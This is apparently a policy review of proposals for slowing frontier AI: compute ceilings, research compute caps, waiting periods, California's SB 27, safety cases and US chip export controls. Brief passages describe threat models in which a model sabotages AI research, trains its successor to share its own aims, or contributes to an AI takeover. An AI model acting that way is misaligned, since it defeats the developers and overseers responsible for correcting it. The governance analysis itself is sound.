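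Scher and colleagues' plan also depends on how capable existing models are, since people could keep running them. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that such models could do much to advance superintelligence. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's internal code. They warn that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as limit training. A treaty signed now would probably need much stricter rules on inference than the one they drafted.

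### Limiting how fast a model runs

Aguirre proposes limiting inference as well as training. Developers could not use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce a model's output, and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of 100,000 H100s at full capacity. Because he applies the limit to systems of connected models, a large team of AI agents working together would presumably count as one system. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

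Aguirre intends the two caps to stop runaway progress to superintelligence. He doesn't expect them to prevent every dangerous model, because a cap would have to be quite low to rule out AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For less extreme models, he combines the caps with legal liability and licensing.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that could halt training above a compute threshold through controls on chips, records of who owns them, and law. They cite 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second as examples from other proposals and do not commit to a threshold themselves, but they propose a way to adjust one. Experts would run a broad set of ability tests on new models and lower the threshold when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. This avoids guessing in advance which test score is dangerous, but somebody still has to choose the initial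 threshold.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling on a new model** | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | None of their own; they cite 10²⁵ |
| **Further training of an old model** | 10²³ FLOP | Counts toward the 10²⁷ total | No separate figure |
| **Oversight below the ceiling** | Approval from 10²² FLOP | Reports from 10²⁵ FLOP | No separate figure |
| **Speed of computation** | Monitoring above 16 H100s, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | Cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second | They cite 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster |

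### How the ceilings compare with current models

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the practice stage. The next table compares these figures with the three ceilings. Its figure for Mythos is the LessWrong reader's guess.

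| Model | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ | Multiple of 10²⁵ | Multiple of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | up to 10²⁶ | up to 100 | up to 10 | up to 0.1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Claude Mythos (guess) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 | 130 | 1.3 |

Aguirre set the ceiling above the compute used to train any model at the time, and it would still have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. The ceiling may soon matter more, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that had just trained a model with as much compute as Grok 4 would reach the ceiling in about five months.

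In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried about Anthropic's disclosure because agreements that rely on monitoring compute assume that dangerous models need a lot of it. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a frontier model, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous one. Another LessWrong user replied that "most" is consistent with Mythos and other leading models having used more. Even so, the figure weakens the case for a ceiling as high as 10²⁷ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, a margin that would last around four years if compute needs kept falling threefold a year.

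### How much would slower compute growth delay AI?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI progress depends on compute. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

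In their theory, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the developer's methods, *A*. Methods improve through experiments, which use compute *E*, and new ideas may become harder to find:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows *λ*/*β* times as fast. The growth of the time horizon is then

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (growth of *C* + (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*)

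where *γ* is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

The theory requires *γ* to stay constant as models get larger. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the training methods within each family were nearly the same. They mostly inferred time horizons from scores on other tests. They estimate that *γ* is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, the test covered only two families, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

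Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows around 2028. Models would handle month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the leveling off is real, the delays are longer still, and models would handle week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

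A training ceiling would slow progress less than these forecasts suggest, because the forecasts assume that experiments slow as well as training. Suppose *C* stops growing at the ceiling and *E* continues as before. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which implies that the time horizon would keep growing at 0.95/1.95, or about 49%, of its former rate. In a version of the theory that includes the work of human researchers, it would grow at roughly a third of that rate.

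Both figures are based on the assumption that better methods require ever more experiments. The authors deliberately exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster without more compute. Their version with human researchers doesn't cover this case because it assumes the research staff grows by only 60% a year. If millions of AI agents can do the same work, a ceiling might delay AI very little. The people who most want a ceiling often expect this to happen, so the forecasts offer them little reassurance.

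### The race that remains

Under a binding ceiling, no developer can gain by training a larger model than its rivals, and none has to build one for fear that a rival will. Developers still compete to find better data, better training techniques and better ways to use extra compute when a model runs.

This may favor smaller developers, who can reach the ceiling without the largest data centers. It could also make the race closer, which adds to the danger in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Methods are easier to hide than data centers, and Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. The danger is greatest with a high ceiling, because a better method can immediately produce a new leading model. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a new general-purpose model would at first be worse than those already in use, so developers would have less reason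 to hurry.

Scher and colleagues' treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many small clusters, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since methods would otherwise keep improving despite the ceiling on training runs. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Enforcement would be harder if AI agents could do the research, which is one reason MIRI wants development to stop before they can.

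Without such restrictions, a ceiling on training runs does not limit most of a developer's research. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI uses for research and development.

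## Caps on research compute and waiting periods for new models

Besides training, developers use research compute for experiments, generating data and running the AI agents that help their staff. A research compute cap limits the total compute for all of these uses, while a waiting period only keeps the newest models out of this work. Proponents of both measures want to slow down AI that builds AI, and in December 2026 a California state senator introduced a bill that would impose both.

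### Counting research compute

A cap is usually a percentage, so to comply with it a company has to know what all its chips are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job, noting the type of chip, the hours and the purpose. A company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and separate the jobs that make models more capable from those that don't. An outside auditor would check the published totals.

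The cap would cover training better models, experimenting on algorithms, generating or filtering data, and running AI agents to help with any of this. It would also cover projects that improve both safety and capabilities. A company could still use as much compute as it liked to serve customers, detect misuse, or do safety research that has little effect on capabilities. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company reallocates its compute, cutting the share for capability research from 64% to 19% and raising the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

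Some work is hard to classify because serving customers can also advance a company's research. This happens if the company trains on their conversations, or if an outside firm uses the company's models to generate training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree to avoid both practices.

A percentage cap also loosens as a company grows. If a company has to cut its research share from 64% to 15% but its total compute triples every year, it will be back to its original amount of research compute in about 16 months. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would instead limit the total amount of research compute that each company may use in a year. A fixed limit doesn't loosen, but it restricts only the largest companies and so lets smaller ones catch up, whereas a percentage cap restricts every company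 and leaves the leader with most of its lead.

### How much a cap slows progress

Suppose a company is suddenly limited to a tenth of its research compute and cuts experiments, AI agents and training in proportion. A version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, gives a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At the median, two months of progress would take about a year.

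The slowdown is less than tenfold because better methods partly make up for the lost compute. Let *T* be the compute that the company spends on training each year, and *S* the quality of its methods, so that doubling *S* makes each FLOP twice as useful. If *E* is all the effective training the company has done so far, then

d*E*/d*t* = *TS*, so the growth rate of *E* is *TS*/*E*

When *T* falls to a tenth of its previous value, the growth rate immediately falls to a tenth too. But *S* keeps rising while *E* barely changes, so growth recovers until *E* is growing as fast as *S*.

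It doesn't recover fully. With fewer experiments and agents, the company's research effort falls by some factor *r*. The company also needs better methods to reach a given *E* with less compute, and better methods are harder to find. If *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, as in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, the lasting slowdown *N* is

*N* = *r* × (10/*N*)^*β*, so *N* = (*r* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1+*β*))

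For example, if research effort falls to a third (*r* = 3) and *β* is 1, the slowdown is √30, or about 5.5.

The sixfold estimate compares two companies with fixed compute, one with ten times as much as the other. It also treats AI progress as a single endless training run. Real companies sometimes have to train a model from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the compute, so the actual slowdown might be somewhat larger. One of the main inputs, how much research depends on experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

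Under a percentage cap, compute would keep growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, a single cut to compute for both experiments and training eventually delays every milestone by as long as the company takes to regain the lost compute, which is 16 months in the example above. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI models improve AI faster and faster, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up a more durable regime.

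### Four options for the US government

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four ways for the US government to slow down frontier developers.

| | What auditors would measure | What a company could not do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full pause** | Share of compute that serves outside customers | Use any compute to improve frontier models | Sell access to existing models |
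| **Minimum shares** | Shares for customers (70%) and published safety research (25%) | Use more than the remaining 5% for capability research | Choose freely how to use that 5%, including on the newest models |
| **Older models only** | Age of each model that helps with AI research | Use models less than about nine months old for AI research | Train and sell new models, with any amount of compute |
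| **Risk ceiling** | Outside assessors' estimates of the danger from each company | Run more than, say, a 1% existential risk per month | Move fast if the assessors agree that it is safe |

The group considered the pause a stopgap that needs almost no preparation. Companies might stockpile training data before the pause, and their staff could still find ways to run models more cheaply during it. The risk ceiling would take the most preparation.

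Under the minimum shares, the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capability research would effectively get a tenth of a company's compute. The group would start with a safety share of only about 5%, to limit the harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share once the publication rules worked. Strict publication rules make cheating pointless, but they also give companies a reason to keep their best models and code out of safety experiments, which makes the results less useful.

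*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether extra compute for safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better services. In Gan's model, the regulator limits both the service customers lose and the delay to any capability. With his baseline limits, taking compute only from customers, and mostly early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The rules he tests that also cut capability research improve on this by at most one percentage point.

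This suggests that a cap adds little if the regulator tolerates only a small loss of service. But the remaining risk is enormous. The model also has only one laboratory, so it leaves out the competition that made a common limit so valuable in Gan's three-company race.

### How a waiting period works

A waiting period starts when a developer finishes training a model. During this period, the developer can test the model and sell access to it but can't use it to build better models. Human researchers and older models can continue that work.

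In a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could make much longer. He points out that companies have used AI models for years to write data-filtering code and make calculations on chips more efficient. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement without any human involvement, and proposes the wait as a way to draw a line between the two.

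The effect of a wait depends on how much better the newest model is than the best one the company may use. If better models doubled the research output of a company's AI agents every year, a 90-day wait would make that output about 16% lower than it would be with the newest model. If output doubled every month, it would be about 87% lower. But the wait would make such rapid doubling unlikely. If each model could be built only with the help of the one before it, ten generations would take at least 900 days, or about two and a half years.

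A cap, by contrast, reduces research compute from the first day, even if AI agents are of little use in research. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month waiting period to allow faster progress than the minimum shares while models are relatively weak, and slower progress once they are strong. Delay is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and models can help more with safety research. A waiting period might also appeal to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, since in that case it would slow companies down very little.

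The public would also get to use a model before the company's researchers could, so people outside the company would see what it can do before it helped build a successor. It would also take longer before a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

A wait of a few months may not achieve much of this. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide distributions. He assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small updates. Lifland welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait. Anthropic has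 adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment.

### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The legislature has not yet considered the bill. The legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

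The bill would apply to "very large frontier developers". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that a company falls into this group if it has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. The spending includes both compute and staff pay. The main provisions would start on different dates:

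- April 1, 2027: the research compute cap and the waiting period
- July 2027: the power of the California Office of Emergency Services to impose further limits
- October 1, 2028: independent verification of companies' reports on their compute

The cap on research compute would be a percentage of the company's compute and would cover training, experiments and AI agents. The waiting period would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and would start at the last change to a model's parameters. During that time, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to make major improvements to the design or training of frontier models. Further training would restart the waiting period because it changes the parameters, which gives companies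 a reason not to keep modifying a finished model.

Becker has not yet filled in the bill's most important numbers: the cap, the length of the waiting period, and the maximum fine as a percentage of revenue. A cap of 60% and a wait of a week would have almost no effect, while a cap of 10% and a wait of nine months would be close to the AI Futures Project's proposals.

The Office of Emergency Services could set further limits on compute, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require companies to use a minimum share of their compute to reduce risks. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome measures. Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their compute use, including their models' capabilities and staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

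In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also welcomed the bill, though one, who writes as Roon, had doubts about limiting fractions of compute. A federal law might override the state's rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Amodei opposes this in most areas and wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

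### Loopholes in the bill

The most detailed criticism of SB 27 comes from supporters. Lifland and colleagues, who advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, think it could "quite optimistically" gain a year or so. They worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company could do its AI research with a new model just below that threshold and never have to wait. They think such a model can probably already outperform the older, larger models that would have completed a wait of several months.

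How much the exemption for smaller models matters depends on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match one trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP three months earlier. Large models from that time would still be better, so the exemption would matter little. It would matter a great deal if AI agents made methods improve much faster, or if companies could distill their newest large models into small ones. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They have a similar worry about the cap, because the $1 billion test appears to count only research on models above the threshold. The cap might not cover a company that moved enough of its research to smaller models.

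A frontier developer could also get around both the cap on research compute and the waiting period by outsourcing its research. Developers may serve customers with a new model from the first day, so a startup could rent the developer's newest model and use it for AI research without waiting. The compute would count as customer service rather than research, and the startup could then sell its results to the developer.

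The bill measures compute by counting operations, and each developer may choose how to count them. Suppose a company has two equally useful sets of chips, but its counting method credits the first set with twice as many operations. If the company uses 30% of its real capacity for research and does all of it on the second set, it can report a research share of 20%. Companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to understate their share. Larsen and Dean would avoid this by measuring chip hours, adjusted for chip quality, but felipecalerof prefers counting operations because he thinks chip hours and spending are easier to manipulate. Under either approach, a standard method for all companies would prevent much of the abuse.

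For 18 months after the cap begins, nobody would independently verify the companies' figures, and the Office of Emergency Services would have no power to audit them. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day per violation or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater. If lawmakers set the percentage very low, a year-long violation could cost as little as $365 million, and the limits would work like a modest tax.

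The bill may also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives even odds that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. His colleagues expect it later that year. If they are right, lawmakers have almost no time to correct a first version that doesn't work.

### Caps and taxes

A government could tax research compute instead of capping it, and let companies decide how much to use. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator unsure of companies' costs should fix a quantity and when it should fix a price.

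Suppose a company uses *x*% of its compute for research. The regulator's best guess is that one more percentage point would be worth 80 − *x* million dollars to the company, but the 80 could turn out to be 60 or 100, with equal probability. At 30%, one more point has an expected value of $50 million to the company and does $50 million of harm to the public, so the regulator could either cap research at 30% of compute or tax it at $50 million a point.

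Under the cap, the company uses 30% whether research turns out to be more or less valuable than expected. Under the tax, it uses 50% if research is more valuable and 10% if it is less. The table shows society's average loss under each policy, compared with what a regulator who knew the true value would choose.

| Harm from one more point | Average loss under the cap | Average loss under the tax |
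|---|---|---|
| $50 million at any share | $200 million | $0 |
| $50 million at 30%, rising by $4 million with each point | $40 million | $640 million |

If harm is constant, the tax works perfectly, because the company does more research only when the gain is greater than the harm. If harm rises steeply, the extra research does far more damage than it is worth. In general,

advantage of the tax over the cap = *σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²)

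where *b* is how fast the harm from an extra point rises, *c* is how fast the company's gain from it falls, and *σ* measures the uncertainty about that gain. In the example, *c* is 1 and *σ* is 20. The cap is better whenever *b* is greater than *c*.

felipecalerof proposes using both. A hard cap would guard against dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control. Below the cap, a progressive tax would slow down research enough for society to adapt to changes that build up gradually. Small developers would pay nothing. He would add a training ceiling, because a company can more easily hide many small experiments than one enormous run. The tax would become less of a restraint over time, since companies will pay more for compute as their methods improve. He counts this partly as an advantage, because it relieves the pressure that builds up under a fixed limit.

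Weitzman's formula assumes that the regulator's mistakes about companies' gains are unrelated to the harm, but in AI the two may be connected. Research compute could suddenly become much more valuable when AI agents learn to do the research themselves, which is also when many people expect the most danger. Companies would then pay the tax and speed up at the worst moment. This strengthens the case for a cap, but a cap protects against catastrophe only if it is below the level at which the danger rises steeply, and nobody knows what that level is.

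### Should safety cases set the pace?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some people would rather let companies move as fast as their safety cases allow than limit everyone's compute. According to Lifland, Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

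In August, the AI Futures Project called its own version, the risk ceiling, its best guess at the ideal system. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much danger each company will create over a coming period. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor share its own aims, the assessors' estimates would rise until the company withdrew the model and fixed the problem. Under a compute cap, the company could keep using the model. A risk ceiling would also reward companies for choosing slower but safer designs, such as models whose reasoning people can read. It would allow rapid progress while the danger was low, whereas under a constant cap most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak.

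The risk ceiling would have to be extraordinarily high by normal standards. The AI Futures Project suggests a risk of roughly 1% per company per month, while the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. With three companies at the limit, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. A monthly ceiling therefore needs a limit on total risk as well. Otherwise, slow development at a steady monthly risk could end up more dangerous than a short burst.

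The estimates would also be hard to trust. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is harder to manipulate in either way, because an outsider can check whether a company exceeded a 15% cap more easily than whether it ran a 1% risk of disaster. An assessor who looks only at the coming month might also give a company no credit for safety research that takes years, or ignore the danger that a rival will steal its models.

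By December, Lifland thought safety cases were the wrong way to set the pace for now and preferred caps on research compute. Existing evidence supports him on the timing. METR has published a risk report based on access to several companies, but it doesn't contain the numerical estimates a ceiling would require. felipecalerof would give safety cases a smaller role, with a higher cap on research compute for companies whose safety cases are approved. Companies would still have a reason to invest in safety, and if assessors approved a bad safety case, the higher cap would limit how fast the company could go.

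## Control over access to advanced chips

Training ceilings and research caps apply only to developers whose own governments impose them. Chip controls can also constrain developers in other countries, because a developer without enough compute can't do a large training run, whatever its country's laws allow. The United States has used chip controls against China since October 2022, so they have a longer record than the other limits discussed so far.

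### What makes chips controllable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas data, code and trained models are easy to copy. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Finally, only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making chips.

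These properties are much weaker for small amounts of compute, which Sastry and colleagues would leave out of any controls. Counting somebody's chips also doesn't show whether they are using them to serve customers or to train a new model.

### From lithography machines to rented servers

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. China can't buy these, but it can still get some older machines and have them serviced. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, urges governments to close this loophole.

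The controls also apply to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, may not make advanced AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei nevertheless obtained thousands of TSMC's wafers through other Chinese design firms, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis. US rules now require foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centers, and are therefore controlled, unless there is good evidence otherwise.

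AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Memory supply is currently Huawei's main bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's largest foundry could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them, but the dies are of little use without memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory shortage should ease by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind.

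Governments can also refuse licenses to export finished chips and servers, though a buyer may secretly pass them on. The last stage of the supply chain is rental, which lets a customer use a chip over the internet without having to move any hardware across a border.

### US controls and their reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, at first controlled chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips, the H800 and H20, to fall just under the limits, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. From November 2023, exporters also needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips were going, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Since then the policy has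 changed direction several times:

- April 2025: The government stopped sales of the H20 to China, then agreed in July to license them again.
- May 2025: The Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January to require licenses for advanced chips worldwide.
- November 10, 2025: The Bureau suspended a rule it had issued on September 30, which extended controls to companies at least half owned by firms on US restriction lists. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) set the suspension to last until November 9, 2026.
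- January 15, 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. The administration had decided in December to allow sales of Nvidia's H200.
- November 19, 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted rental to Chinese companies and formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

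The H200 dates from 2024 and isn't Nvidia's best chip, but it is still useful for frontier work. The think tank IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of that generation. Under the January rule (Federal Register, 2026), shipments of a product to China may be at most half of those to US customers. Buyers must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

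### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to buy. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. In August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, US officials began mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

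The November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its processing performance is about 16,000 and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take about 11 weeks to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, and more than five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

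The Bureau will decide each license application on its merits, so the rule is not a flat ban. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rental restrictions exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. This exemption may be hard to police, since a company can switch the same chips to training a language model.

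*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes another gap: Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The paper also cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, so the rule may already be having an effect.

China also has export controls. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which companies need a license to export. Such rules limit where Chinese technology may go but not what Chinese developers may build, so they do little to slow those developers.

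### How much compute reaches China

Nobody has a reliable count of China's AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's data from April 2026 implies a world total of about 20 million. If the two figures describe roughly the same period, the rest of the world, led by the United States, has about six times as much AI compute as China.

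Smugglers have supplied a large part of China's compute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute.

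Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. It first added up alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It then made a separate estimate from investigative reports on how many vendors sell smuggled chips and how much they sell. The two estimates overlap substantially, but both depend on what journalists and investigators happened to find.

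Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such figures rarely match exactly, partly because countries differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country. The statistics also include ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit for shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia, which is far too high for the shipments to have been only ordinary servers.

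Individual smuggling cases are hard to settle. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented chips to Alibaba and others. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, but thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licenses.

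### How long a lead chips can buy

In May 2026, Anthropic said American models led the best Chinese models by "at least several months" and called the chip controls "incredibly successful". Skeptics might consider several months a small gain from more than three years of controls.

Fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold yearly savings from better methods together make the effective compute of the best models grow about 15-fold a year. If two countries have equally good methods and devote the same share of their compute to their largest training runs, then

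lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to several estimates of the gap. Two come from IFP's projections of the compute each country would acquire in 2026, and the elevenfold gap is from a study that Anthropic cites. The last column supposes that AI agents have greatly accelerated progress.

| Situation | Compute ratio | Lag at 15-fold growth | Lag at 100-fold growth |
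|---|---|---|---|
| China may buy Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down recent chip | just under 4 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Rough current gap | 6 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Stronger US restrictions | 11 | 11 months | 6 months |
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 | 15 months | 9 months |

So a lag of several months is about what a sixfold gap in compute should produce, and closing the remaining loopholes might lengthen it less than supporters hope. If perfect enforcement cut China's compute in half, the lag would grow by only about three months. The same gap in compute also produces a shorter lag when progress is faster, although more progress would happen in each month.

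Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. At 15-fold annual growth, a 24-month lead would require a 225-fold gap in compute if compute were the only difference. Anthropic argues that compute isn't the only difference, because a country with less of it can run fewer experiments and will find better methods more slowly. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies name compute as a main constraint. Critics reply that scarcity forces developers to become more efficient, but Anthropic says Chinese innovations have not yet made up for the shortage.

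None of this proves how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls. A better test may come in 2027, if the new rule cuts off access to rented chips.

### Limits built into the chips

Smuggling would be harder if chips could prove where they were. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Since no signal travels faster than light,

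distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, but not Kuala Lumpur. In the Megaspeed audit, Nvidia had to look for the chips in data centers and warehouses. Checking location by response time would be quicker, but it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that is where it should be.

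Chips could be designed to run at full speed only while they held a valid digital license, which their maker or a regulator would issue for a limited time. A smuggled chip would become useless when its license ran out, and a government could refuse to renew the licenses of a developer that broke a training ceiling. Sastry and colleagues also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, and limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would make it hard to combine thousands of them for one large run.

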